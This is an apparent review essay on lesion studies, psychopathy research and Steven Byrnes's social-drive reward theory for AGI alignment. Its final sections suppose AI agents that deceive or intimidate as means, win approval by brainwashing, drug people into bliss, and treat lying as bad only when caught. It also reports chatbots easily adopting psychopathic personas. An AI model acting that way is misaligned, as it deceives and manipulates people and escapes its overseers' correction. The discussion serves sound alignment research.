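Nerve fibres often run through one area on their way to another. A lesion that cuts them can impair a function that the damaged area does not perform. The best-known example concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Damage there can make people impulsive and emotionally unstable, a change that clinicians have called acquired sociopathy.

Such patients also have trouble with reversal learning, in which a person or animal learns which of two objects brings a reward and then has to switch when the reward moves to the other object. Monkeys had similar trouble after surgeons removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction. Many researchers concluded that this area lets an animal change its behaviour when rewards change.

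Suction removes everything in its path, including passing fibres, whereas chemicals such as ibotenic acid kill nerve cells but spare those fibres. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, reports that chemical lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex impair reversal learning much less than suction lesions do. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* reports no impairment in macaques after chemical lesions. The earlier conclusion, drawn from suction lesions, had credited the orbitofrontal cortex with an ability that depends at least partly on something else.

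Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, identified some of the fibres that are damaged when surgeons remove the orbitofrontal cortex by suction. These fibres carry the chemical messenger acetylcholine to the anterior cingulate cortex, further back in the frontal lobe. Some effects of the old operation may therefore come from disruption of the anterior cingulate cortex, which the surgeons did not touch.

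The macaque study looked for the circuit that does support reversal learning. Nine animals learned reversal tasks, ten learned similar tasks without reversals, and ten learned no tasks. Scans before and after showed that reversal learning was associated with changes in grey matter in several frontal areas, including the cingulate cortex and the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex. These changes make it unlikely that reversal learning depends on one small area of cortex, though they do not prove that each area is necessary.

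Strokes, tumours and head injuries damage fibres passing through the affected area as well as the area itself. In monkeys, researchers can compare suction lesions with chemical lesions that spare these fibres, but they cannot make this comparison in patients. The deposits in Urbach-Wiethe disease can also spread into tissue around the amygdala, so even these unusually selective lesions may interrupt some connections between other areas.

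### Effects in distant regions

Even a lesion that cuts no passing fibres can disturb regions that used to exchange signals with the damaged one. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* reports brain scans of five people with damage to the basolateral amygdala and 12 healthy people as they looked at threatening faces and bodies. The patients had less activity at the front tip of the temporal lobe and more in parts of the prefrontal cortex. A change in these patients' behaviour could come from either region, and the extra prefrontal activity could be a disturbance or compensation for one. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* similarly proposes that when patients neglect one side of space after a stroke deep in the brain, the stroke may have broken links between intact areas of cortex.

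Since 2015, many researchers have tried to trace such effects with lesion network mapping. *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization* (Joutsa, Corp and Fox, 2022) starts from the observation that lesions in different places can cause the same symptom, perhaps because those places belong to the same network. For each patient, a researcher marks the site of the lesion on a standard brain, then uses scans of healthy people, often 1,000 of them, to find other regions whose activity usually rises and falls with activity at that site. The researcher then combines the maps from all patients and looks for regions connected to most of the lesions. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* applied the method to 61 people's brain injuries and reported two patterns associated with aggression.

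Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that published maps for addiction, migraine and schizophrenia looked much alike. They showed that the standard procedure amounts to

map = Σₛ mₛC,

where C is a table of the correlations between every pair of regions in healthy brains, and mₛ picks out the rows for the regions damaged in patient s. The procedure adds up rows of one fixed table. If the lesions are widely scattered, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which just measures how strongly each region is connected to the rest of the brain.

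Suppose one region has a correlation of 0.5 with every other region, while all other pairs have a correlation of 0.1. If a disease damages ten of the other regions, the average of their correlation maps will show 0.5 at the well-connected region, 0.19 at the damaged ones and 0.1 everywhere else. The average map for a disease that damages ten different regions will peak in the same place.

Real data gave similar results. Van den Heuvel and colleagues took a published map for lesions that disturb people's sense of controlling their own actions and replaced the lesions with random ones 1,000 times. The median correlation between the random maps and the original was 0.84. Of 102 published maps, 78 significantly resembled the overall pattern of connections in healthy brains. The average correlation between the published maps, ignoring sign, was only 0.40, so they still differed from one another.

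The method's developers say they already knew about this problem. Aaron Boes told The Transmitter, in *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, that his group uses carefully matched comparison patients and checks whether its maps predict symptoms in new people. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their data and concluded that their findings were specific to particular conditions. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), Siddiqi objects that the critics left out the tests comparing one condition with others. Van den Heuvel replies that extra tests cannot solve the basic problem, because every map still comes from a single table of connections. Fox concedes that his group never published clear instructions for the full analysis.

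Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer the defenders better evidence in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only the regions where the real lesions gave a stronger result than the random ones. Some regions passed this test for visual problems (40 patients), amnesia (43) and stuttering (20). As one would hope, no regions passed for 100 artificial lesions or for 100 lesions taken from a mixture of conditions. No regions passed for migraine either, but that analysis used just 11 locations and might have missed a real effect.

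Van den Heuvel and colleagues had run a similar test on 78 maps, and 70 of them failed. Together, the results suggest that the method can detect something specific to a condition but that many published maps do not. Passing the test shows only that lesions behind a symptom favour certain places or their connections, which a simple map of the damage might also reveal. For example, when Cui and colleagues studied the lesions behind visual problems, they mainly identified the visual cortex.

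Even a sound map would not identify the part responsible for the symptom. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that the method relies on correlations, so it cannot show which pathway causes the symptom or whether a treatment should activate or inhibit it. The paper recommends using the maps to choose which circuits to test in animals. The maps also miss how each patient's brain has adapted, because the connection data come from other people. AM and BG would have nearly identical maps, although only AM recognises fearful faces.

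## From a diagnosis to one missing part: psychopathy

People with psychopathy are grouped only by a score, whereas the twins AM and BG both have amygdala damage that is visible on a scan. The score usually comes from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, usually reads their prison or hospital file, and scores 20 items such as superficial charm, lack of empathy and poor control of behaviour. Each item gets 0 points for no evidence, 1 for some and 2 for pervasive evidence. Totals range from 0 to 40, and researchers usually call 30 or more high psychopathy.

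Eight of the items form Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as deceit and callousness. Ten form Factor 2, which covers an impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial way of life. The other two belong to neither factor.

### Different ways to score 30

Suppose one man scores 2 on the first fifteen items and 0 on the last five, and another scores 0 on the first five and 2 on the rest. Both total 30, but they have only ten traits in common.

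To count all the ways of scoring exactly 30, let k be the number of items with a score of 0. Those items account for 2k of the ten missing points, so another 10 − 2k items must have a score of 1. The number of patterns is

Σ C(20, k) × C(20 − k, 10 − 2k), for k from 0 to 5,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This comes to 8,533,660. Most of these patterns probably never occur, because the traits tend to go together. But no single item is necessary, as Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, point out. Someone who scores 0 for lack of empathy can still reach 38.

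Real scores also vary considerably. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) studied 804 prisoners. Factor 1 scores ranged from 8 to the maximum of 16 among the 178 men who scored 30 or more overall, and from 0 to 12 among the 289 who scored 20 or less. Some men in the low group therefore had more of the interpersonal and emotional traits than some men in the high group.

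The two factors were also associated with different gaps in self-reported empathy. On a questionnaire, men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern for unfortunate people, and men with higher Factor 2 scores reported less inclination to see things from another person's point of view. Two men with the same total score could therefore have different gaps in empathy.

The same data do support the more modest part of Byrnes's argument, that psychopathy is compatible with ordinary intelligence. The high scorers had an average IQ of 100 and the low scorers 98.6, and the researchers had excluded only two men for an IQ below 70. This is much better evidence than acquaintance with a couple of sociopaths. But these men were all in prison, so their IQs do not show that they could carry out long plans successfully. Nearly every study that uses the PCL-R recruits offenders, while studies of the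 general public mostly use questionnaires that define psychopathy differently from one another.

### Three proposed causes

Psychologists have long looked for a single cause behind the profile. David Lykken proposed that people with psychopathy feel too little fear. A child who does not dread punishment learns little from it, and so develops less restraint than other children. The idea agrees with Hervey Cleckley's early clinical descriptions, which *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* quotes as calling the typical psychopath "incapable of anxiety". In Lykken's best-known experiment, a buzzer warned people that an electric shock was coming, and those with psychopathy sweated less as they waited. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* recounts the experiment, but its own results point to people who enjoy fear,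 and so presumably feel it.

In James Blair's account, a typical child who hits a playmate finds the playmate's fear or sadness unpleasant to see, and comes to associate hitting with that unpleasantness. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, Blair thinks that a faulty amygdala impairs this learning in people with psychopathy, so they are less deterred from using aggression to get what they want. His theory also covers learning from other punishments and rewards, so it overlaps with Lykken's.

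Joseph Newman and his colleagues attribute psychopathy to a fault in attention. On their account, a person with psychopathy who is concentrating on a goal notices too little else, including signs of danger. The same person can feel ordinary fear when they are paying attention to the danger.

The table gives the simplest version of what each account predicts about a person's emotional response.

| Account | Threat to oneself, in focus | Threat to oneself, out of focus | Another person's distress, in focus |
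|---|---|---|---|
| Lykken: too little fear | Weak | Weak | May be normal |
| Blair: poor learning from distress | Weak, if the person has to learn the threat | Weak, if the person has to learn the threat | Weak |
| Newman: narrow attention | Normal | Weak | Normal |

Newman's account also predicts trouble with information that has no emotional content, when it lies outside the person's focus. Only Blair's account attributes callousness directly to a weak response to other people's distress. If either of the other accounts is right, a person could behave callously even with that response intact.

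### Attention and fear

People startle more strongly at a sudden noise when they expect something unpleasant, so researchers can use the startle to measure fear. In *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2011) measured fear this way in 87 prisoners. The four conditions varied whether the prisoners had to focus on a sign of threat or on something else, and whether that sign came early or late. Prisoners with psychopathy showed less fear than other prisoners only when they were already focusing on something else before the sign of threat appeared.

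Lykken's account predicts a deficit in all four conditions. The result favours Newman's account, provided the deficit really was larger in the one condition where it was significant and did not just narrowly miss significance in the others. The researchers used a new sample, and their earlier experiments had also linked the fear deficit to attention.

Experiments on learned fear are less consistent. Researchers regularly present one picture or sound before something unpleasant and another without it, then measure whether the person's body comes to respond differently to the two. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* found that offenders with very high PCL-R scores showed weak or absent learned sweating responses, and that the emotional traits accounted for most of this. Yet the offenders with the largest deficits rated the faces that predicted the unpleasant event more negatively than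 the safe ones. They had apparently learned to dislike those faces, or at least that they were expected to say they did.

*Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (Schultz et al., 2016) divided people with psychopathy by how anxious they were. The less anxious (primary) group showed robust learned fear, while the more anxious (secondary) group did not. One would expect the reverse if a lack of fear were the core of the condition. Both groups also had larger amygdala responses than the controls, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Blair's theory. If the two groups really differ, the average for a sample of offenders will depend on the proportion of each group in it.

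Tests of Blair's account with faces have had mixed results too. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* measured how quickly 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without responded to faces. Psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to the difference in response time between fearful and neutral faces (r = −0.04), and the data were about six times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one. But reaction times measure how fast people process a face, and someone could see fear as quickly as anyone else without being troubled by it.

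### Asking people to empathise

Most experiments on emotion in psychopathy have recorded people's reactions while they only looked or listened. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, argue that such experiments show that people with psychopathy do not respond normally, but not that they are unable to. To test whether they are able to, researchers have to ask them to try to respond normally.

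In a 2013 study described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and their colleagues scanned people in three situations: watching clips of a hand being hurt, watching while imagining what the person in the clip felt, and undergoing the same treatment themselves. In healthy people, watching someone else's pain activates some of the same brain areas as feeling it. Offenders with psychopathy showed less of this overlap than controls when they simply watched, but about as much when told to imagine the other person's experience. Keysers told BBC News, as quoted in The Scientist, that these offenders have a switch for empathy, and that "by default, it seems to be off."

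Shane and Groat extended the idea to people's own emotions. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole in Albuquerque, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The participants saw pictures of subjects such as snakes, dead bodies and people crying. Before each picture, they received an instruction to watch naturally, or to increase or decrease whatever emotion it evoked.

When the high scorers just watched, they had weaker responses than the others in several areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, but not in the amygdala. When they tried to increase their emotion, no area responded less than in the other groups. In the left insula, an area involved in feeling the state of one's own body, higher PCL-R scores went with weaker responses during watching, but this relationship disappeared when people tried to increase their emotion.

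Reading this as a normal capacity for emotion has two problems. First, with 15 high scorers and 52 others, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, even before correction for testing many areas. The study would therefore probably have missed a moderate deficit in the high scorers while they were trying. Second, participants also rated their feelings from 1 to 4, and these ratings did not differ significantly between groups, even when people just watched. Either the scale was too crude or participants answered too politely to show a real difference in feeling, or the weaker brain response did not mean weaker feeling.

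The extra activity might also come from effort. Shane and Groat compared trying to increase an emotion with trying to decrease it, since both take effort. The left insula and amygdala, among other areas, were more active when participants tried to increase the emotion. This is a sensible check, but participants were bad at decreasing the emotion. No area became less active when they tried, and several became more active.

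A larger experiment gave a different result. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored high on psychopathy. The prisoners saw pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined the accident happening either to themselves or to someone else. High scorers responded more strongly than low scorers when they imagined it happening to themselves, and less strongly when they imagined it happening to someone else. Both differences appeared in the right anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex, two areas that are usually active when people feel pain or see others in pain.

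This is roughly what Blair's account predicts. The high scorers could respond to the idea of pain and were following an instruction to think about another person, yet that person's pain affected them less. The correlations were modest, however. When the prisoners imagined another person's pain, Factor 1 scores correlated at −0.27 with activity in the insula and −0.26 with activity in the right amygdala, so each correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in activity between prisoners.

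Differences in the instructions may explain part of the disagreement with Meffert's group. The prisoners in Decety's study had to imagine an accident happening to someone else, which they could do without considering how that person felt, whereas Meffert's participants had to imagine the feeling itself. Decety and colleagues also had no condition in which prisoners simply watched, so their experiment cannot show whether the response would have been even weaker without the instruction.

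Decety and colleagues also found that, while imagining another person in pain, high scorers had more activity than low scorers in the ventral striatum, which is active when people expect a reward. A missing response would not explain this. The researchers suggest that some high scorers may enjoy other people's distress. That is a guess based on activity in one area, which may also respond to other things. If it is right, these men have a motive that other people don't, whether or not they also lack one.

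None of the three experiments tested whether people who raised their response would then help the person in pain. A man might produce the activity by recalling his own injuries and remain just as willing to injure someone else.

### Brain imaging

Many researchers regard psychopathy as a brain disorder, and lawyers have presented brain scans in death-penalty hearings, according to *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava et al., 2021). If one faulty component in a fixed location caused psychopathy, studies should consistently find a difference there.

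Some meta-analyses do report consistent differences. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 studies of brain activity during tasks. Psychopathy was associated with more activity in areas that included the amygdala and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and with less in part of the anterior cingulate cortex. But two years earlier, Timm Poeppl and colleagues had found less activity in the same small part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex where Deming and Koenigs found more.

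Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, again found differences in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and two other frontal areas. They take this as confirmation of earlier results, but it is only partly independent because Poeppl was on this team too.

Meta-analyses of this kind pool the locations of reported effects, so studies that find no effect contribute nothing. Deming and Koenigs had also left out studies that examined only selected areas. In 2024 they counted null results as well, working with several colleagues including Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava, who had questioned the consistency of this research in 2017. They reviewed 101 studies of three areas in the middle of the frontal lobes. These studies reported 1,573 tests, of which 85.4% showed no significant relationship with psychopathy.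 Some of the same researchers had earlier found that at least 76.5% of results for the amygdala and 64.1% of results for grey matter across the brain were null.

A count of null results cannot by itself show that there is no difference, because a small but real effect could produce mostly null results. Suppose PCL-R scores really correlate at 0.2 with activity in some area. A study of 22 people, the average size among the smallest third of studies of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, would detect this correlation about 14% of the time at the usual 5% level. A study of 123 people, the average among the largest third, would detect it about 60% of the time. Because imaging studies test thousands of points at once, they often need a much stricter threshold. At 0.001, even the larger study would detect the correlation only about 14% of the time.

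Low power is a poorer explanation for effects in opposite directions. If psychopathy consistently reduced activity in an area, nearly all the significant results in the larger studies should be reductions. Among the largest third of studies of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, 30% found more activity in people with higher total scores and 25% found less, with some finding both. The locations were also scattered. Deming and colleagues plotted the 14 places where researchers had reported that higher scores went with less activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and only four lay at least half inside that area.

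Defenders of a consistent deficit can reply that these studies used very different tasks, and that a lack of concern should show up mainly when a task calls for concern. Some evidence supports this. Among studies that used empathy tasks and tested how brain activity related to total scores, 37.5% found reduced activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, compared with 13.3% of studies overall. But only ten studies of this area used empathy tasks, and three of them came from one research group and probably shared participants.

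Another reply is that total scores hide opposite effects. Decety and colleagues cite a study of 200 young adults in which people with more of the interpersonal traits had weaker amygdala responses to fearful faces, while people with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle had stronger responses to angry faces. These effects involved different faces. But if a single response fell with Factor 1 (interpersonal and emotional traits) as much as it rose with Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial traits), it could be unrelated to the total score. However, Deming and colleagues also counted tests of each factor separately, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 91% of the tests for Factor 1 and 86% of those for Factor 2 were null.

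The difference in psychopathy may lie in how brain areas work together. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* found no significant reduction in amygdala or dorsal anterior cingulate cortex responses when women with higher PCL-R scores watched people harm or help each other. But their right amygdala had weaker links with many other areas. Deming and colleagues recommend that researchers study such networks next. Such a fault could still impair concern, but it would be harder to describe as the loss of one part.

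Radecki and colleagues' study of 804 men is much less limited by sample size. It found a larger cortical surface in psychopathy, although the researchers had expected reductions because earlier studies had most often found less grey matter. Higher Factor 1 scores were associated with greater surface area in 103 of 360 cortical regions, and higher Factor 2 scores in only three. Cortical thickness did not differ between men with high and low total scores.

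The groups differed in total surface area by 0.39 standard deviations after adjusting for age, IQ and head size. At that size, a randomly chosen high scorer would have a larger adjusted surface area than someone from the other group about 61% of the time. When Radecki and colleagues used surface area to predict Factor 1 scores in men whose data were not used to build the model, it accounted for 8% of the variation, with a confidence interval from 2% to 13%. Surface area did not predict Factor 2 scores or self-reported empathy.

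This is good evidence that the interpersonal and emotional traits have some physical basis in the cortex, and that the imaging results are not all noise. But the difference is small, extends over more than a quarter of the areas, and is in the opposite direction from what researchers expected based on deficit theories.

### Inferring a component from the diagnosis

The imaging results do not show a consistent location that would independently support a component for concern. They do not rule one out either, because a component need not have its own location, as the artificial networks with separate subspaces showed. Without support from imaging, a claim that people with psychopathy lack such a component has to rest on their behaviour and on experiments that distinguish between the rival accounts.

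A high PCL-R score is a poor way to select people for those experiments, since they can reach it with different traits and possibly for different reasons. Researchers could instead follow Caramazza and Coltheart's advice to study single symptoms, selecting people for a marked lack of concern, whatever their total score, and testing each of them several times. The strongest evidence for a missing component would be a person who responds normally to their own pain, pays attention to someone else's and tries to share it, but still shows no response to it and will not give up anything to stop it. Decety's high scorers came closest to this as a group, but nobody measured what they would give up, and a group average does not show that any one of them fits the whole description.

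If responses do become normal when people with psychopathy try to empathize, that is a problem for Byrnes's suggestion that a drive can be set so low that it is practically absent, because instructions should do little for such a drive. Meffert's results fit better with a drive that people with psychopathy have but that the sight of suffering does not usually activate. However, her participants may have reached a similar brain state another way, by imagining the pain as their own.

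For now, we can conclude from the diagnosis that a person of ordinary intelligence can show very little concern for others. We cannot tell from it whether that person lacks a drive to care about others, has one that is rarely active, or has one that a competing motive outweighs.

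## From a clinical profile to a term in a reward function

A programmer imitating a callous person would have to write different code depending on why the person is callous. If the person has no drive to care about others, the reward function has no term for other people's welfare. If the drive exists but is rarely active, the function has that term, but its input is usually zero. If a competing motive is stronger, the term works but another one is larger. Choosing between these explanations takes a theory of how the brain computes social rewards, and Byrnes has proposed one.

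### Four rewards from one circuit

Byrnes's theory starts from the problem of how innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem could pick out the pattern in the cortex that means a friend is happy. The cortex learns what friends and insults are, but it stores this knowledge in patterns without labels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that a "compassion / spite circuit" solves the problem in four steps.

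1. Simple innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a human being, and switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person". Learning extends the signal to people who are out of sight.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own body. If the cortex represents a feeling at that moment, it is probably a feeling that the cortex associates with the other person. The brain has already learned which of these patterns go with its own pleasure and displeasure, so it can now read the other person's in the same way.
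3. A setting that runs from enemy to friend determines the sign. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, and an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant.
4. The person's own arousal determines the size. Your boss's mood affects you more than your neighbour's does, because more depends on it.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four rewards, according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

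| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want your friend to be happy | Approval Reward: you want your friend to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

"Sympathy" and "approval" describe types of occasion, not parts of the brain. Both come from the same circuit, which responds strongly when someone looks you in the eye or says hello. At such moments that person is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want their good opinion as well as their happiness.

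Yet some people crave approval and care little how others feel, while others do the reverse. Byrnes explains both patterns with a single circuit. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want approval much more than she learns compassion. He suggests that many autistic people are closer to the opposite case, because they notice people in the distance but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

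If Byrnes is right, these two groups could show a double dissociation between wanting approval and feeling compassion, even though both desires come from one circuit. A designer who inferred two mechanisms from this dissociation would write two reward terms where the brain has one. Byrnes says he has not checked a related prediction, that people with low arousal tend to care more about status relative to compassion.

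In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls the theory's division between learned and innate parts of the brain "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about its account of how the brain reads other people's feelings. He calls the compassion / spite circuit "much more new and speculative", and "oversimplified at best". He does not know which cells hold the friend-or-enemy setting, but guesses they are somewhere in the hypothalamus.

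He also doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter. In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader proposed recording people's facial muscles while they switched between admiring and condemning the same person. The theory implies that nobody can see someone as a friend and an enemy at the same instant, so the two expressions should not appear together. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. The expressions might alternate too fast to separate, for example, or the person might be thinking about something else.

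This is candid, but it weakens any support the theory might get from patients. If the theory can accommodate either result of an experiment designed to test it, it can probably accommodate most clinical profiles too.

### How the circuit can fail

A formula makes it easier to see what a fault in such a circuit would look like. The one below is a simplification and does not come from Byrnes:

reward = c × l × f.

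Here c is 1 if the brain detects a person and 0 if it does not. Liking, l, runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend. The feeling the brain perceives in the other person, f, runs from −1 for agony to 1 for bliss. To include arousal, we can multiply the product by a gain, g, which is normally 1.

Suppose a friend (l = 0.8) is in pain (f = −0.5). The reward is 1 × 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, which is unpleasant and gives a reason to help. If an enemy (l = −0.8) is in the same pain, the reward is +0.4. The table shows how different changes affect these two rewards.

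| Change | Reward when a friend is in pain | Reward when an enemy is in pain |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| The brain does not detect people as people (c = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The brain does not read their feelings (f = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The whole response is weak (g = 0.1) | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Negative liking counts as zero | −0.4 | 0 |

The three faults in the middle rows all produce someone who is hardly troubled by a friend's pain. An observer would call each of them callous, but only the weak response resembles a drive that has been turned down. In the other two cases, the mechanism that turns a friend's pain into displeasure is intact but never receives the information that a friend is in pain.

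A single fault also removes several drives. If c is 0, a friend's praise brings no pleasure and an enemy's anger holds no attraction, so sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation all disappear. A clinician who tested each drive would record four deficits, and someone who assumed that each deficit had its own component would look for four faults.

Byrnes's four rewards all come from one product, which has no weight for sympathy alone, so a designer could not drop one of them by setting its weight to zero, as they could in a weighted sum. A programmer could add a detector for whether the other person is thinking about the agent, and use it to switch off the reward for approval. But this would be a new design, and we could not predict its behavior from Phoebe and her opposites.

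Strong sympathy can also look like callousness. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that a friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, and that looking away stops the unpleasantness just as effectively as helping. Suppose that watching gives a reward of −0.4, that helping brings the friend back to neutral but takes effort worth −0.3, and that looking away takes effort worth only −0.05. Looking away then gives the highest reward, so a strongly sympathetic person may look away.

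Making the sympathy ten times stronger lowers the reward for watching to −4 and does not change the other two rewards, so looking away is still the best choice. With a tenth of the normal sympathy, the reward for watching is −0.04, and the person stands there and watches. None of the three people helps, and a person who looks away may be the most sympathetic of them.

Byrnes thinks people help partly because of approval. If the friend is grateful (f = 0.5), the helper gains 0.4 and ends up at +0.1, which is better than looking away. A person with normal sympathy who lost only the pleasure of being liked might therefore stop helping and seem to have lost sympathy.

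### Leaving out spite

Byrnes thinks an AGI can and should do without Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests fixing the friend-or-enemy setting so that it is always positive. The last row of the table shows a similar change, replacing l with max(l, 0), the larger of l and zero. With this change, an enemy's pain brings no pleasure and sympathy for friends is unchanged.

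A programmer can remove the negative half of a setting in the formula and keep the positive half with one line of code, whether or not any clinician has ever met a patient who lacked only spite. Injuries and genes may be unable to separate the two halves this way.

Byrnes argues that sympathy for victims is enough to make an agent without spite oppose bullies, because an agent that wants the victims' suffering to stop has a reason to stop the bully.

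He takes another problem more seriously. In his theory, the brain recognises other people's feelings using patterns it has learned from its own. An AGI that has never felt spite might therefore fail to recognise it in people, so a change to l could damage f. He considers keeping spite at a very low level, or including it only during training. Programmers might also search the trained system for its concepts of human emotions and label them directly, and then the AGI might not need to have the emotions itself.

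A reader of the same post objected more broadly, suspecting that whatever produces the friendly half of the circuit will tend to produce the hostile half too, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. Byrnes guesses that the two halves depend on different groups of cells in the hypothalamus, even if they work in similar ways.

The objection is weak as a claim about the reward function. The reader describes no mechanism that would bring the hostile half back, and max(l, 0) never rewards an enemy's pain, however capable the agent becomes. The objection is stronger as a claim about behaviour, because removing the reward for hostility removes only hostility for its own sake. An agent that cares about its friends still has a reason to fight anyone who threatens them, and it may learn to deceive or intimidate as a means to other goals.

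The friendly drives could also go wrong. Byrnes warns that human social instincts have always operated in a human body, within a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives may lead to different behaviour in an AGI. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure rewarding to the agent, and a powerful agent with no other social reward might drug everyone into permanent bliss. Approval Reward discourages this because people would object, but a powerful enough agent could also win their approval by brainwashing them.

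Byrnes wavers on whether honesty and kindness would survive in an agent that nobody could catch or punish. He concludes that such motives can exist but that "it's not automatic". Clinical cases help little here, because no patient has ever been beyond detection and punishment.

### Sociopathy as a warning

Byrnes uses capable sociopaths to argue that intelligence does not need social drives, whereas researchers at the University of Southern California use sociopaths to argue that an intelligent machine without feelings is dangerous. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) divide empathy into a cognitive part, working out what someone feels, and an affective part, being moved by it. Most work on artificial empathy deals with the cognitive part or with putting on a sympathetic manner, which they say promotes sociopathic behaviour.

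*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable, 2026) describes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's proposed remedy. Programmers would give a machine internal variables that represent its own health, and the machine would try to keep them in balance. Harming others would upset the balance, so the machine would act as if the harm were happening to itself.

Crable also reports on Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at USC who prompts chatbots to take on psychopathic and other antisocial personalities. The chatbots do this easily and often go further than the prompt asks, while strongly prosocial prompts only make them neutral. This is worrying for anyone who deploys a chatbot, but it is poor evidence of a missing component. A model that can play a callous character on request has learned how such characters talk, which an actor can also do without being callous.

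Byrnes also uses the word "sociopath" about AI, but his argument there doesn't depend on any premise about patients. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that future artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. His reason is that an algorithm that searches for whatever actions best achieve a goal will use any means available, so "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He exempts today's language models because he thinks they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people. One reader replied that companies now use more and more reinforcement learning to train them, which weakens the case for exempting them.

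The USC argument depends on an assumption about patients, that sociopaths read other people's feelings well but do harm because they do not share them. Research on psychopathy only partly supports this. People who score high on psychopathy can have different gaps in empathy, and they may respond to another person's pain when they try to imagine it.

A better argument for the group's view comes from artificial agents. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained an agent that had food and was paired with a partner that could not reach any. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and only food restored it. The first agent could eat or pass food to its partner, and a round ended early if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

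The agent earned reward by reducing a quantity D, which measures how far its energy is from a healthy level. In some versions, the partner's need counted as well:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner).

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent.

| Can the agent see the partner's energy? | Does the partner's need count in D? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
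| No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Yes | Yes | Passes food mostly when the partner needs it |

Seeing the partner's need did not make the agent help. Yoshida and Man could predict this because they had already worked out that eating was always the best way for the agent to maintain its own energy. The experiment therefore clearly illustrates what follows from a reward function that leaves out others.

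In another experiment, the agent walked along a row of five squares to fetch the food. It also had to infer the partner's energy from an outward expression, using a decoder it trained on its own expressions. When the agent inferred the partner's need but that need didn't affect its reward, the pair survived for an average of 342 steps. When the need did affect its reward, they survived for an average of 2,812. With an untrained decoder, which estimated the partner's energy poorly, the average was 1,182 (95% confidence interval about 390 to 1,970).

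Faults in the reward and in perception both shortened the partner's life. In the formula, the 0.5 corresponds to l and the decoder's output to f. Yoshida and Man could tell the two faults apart because they had created them, but someone who saw only that the partner had starved early could not.

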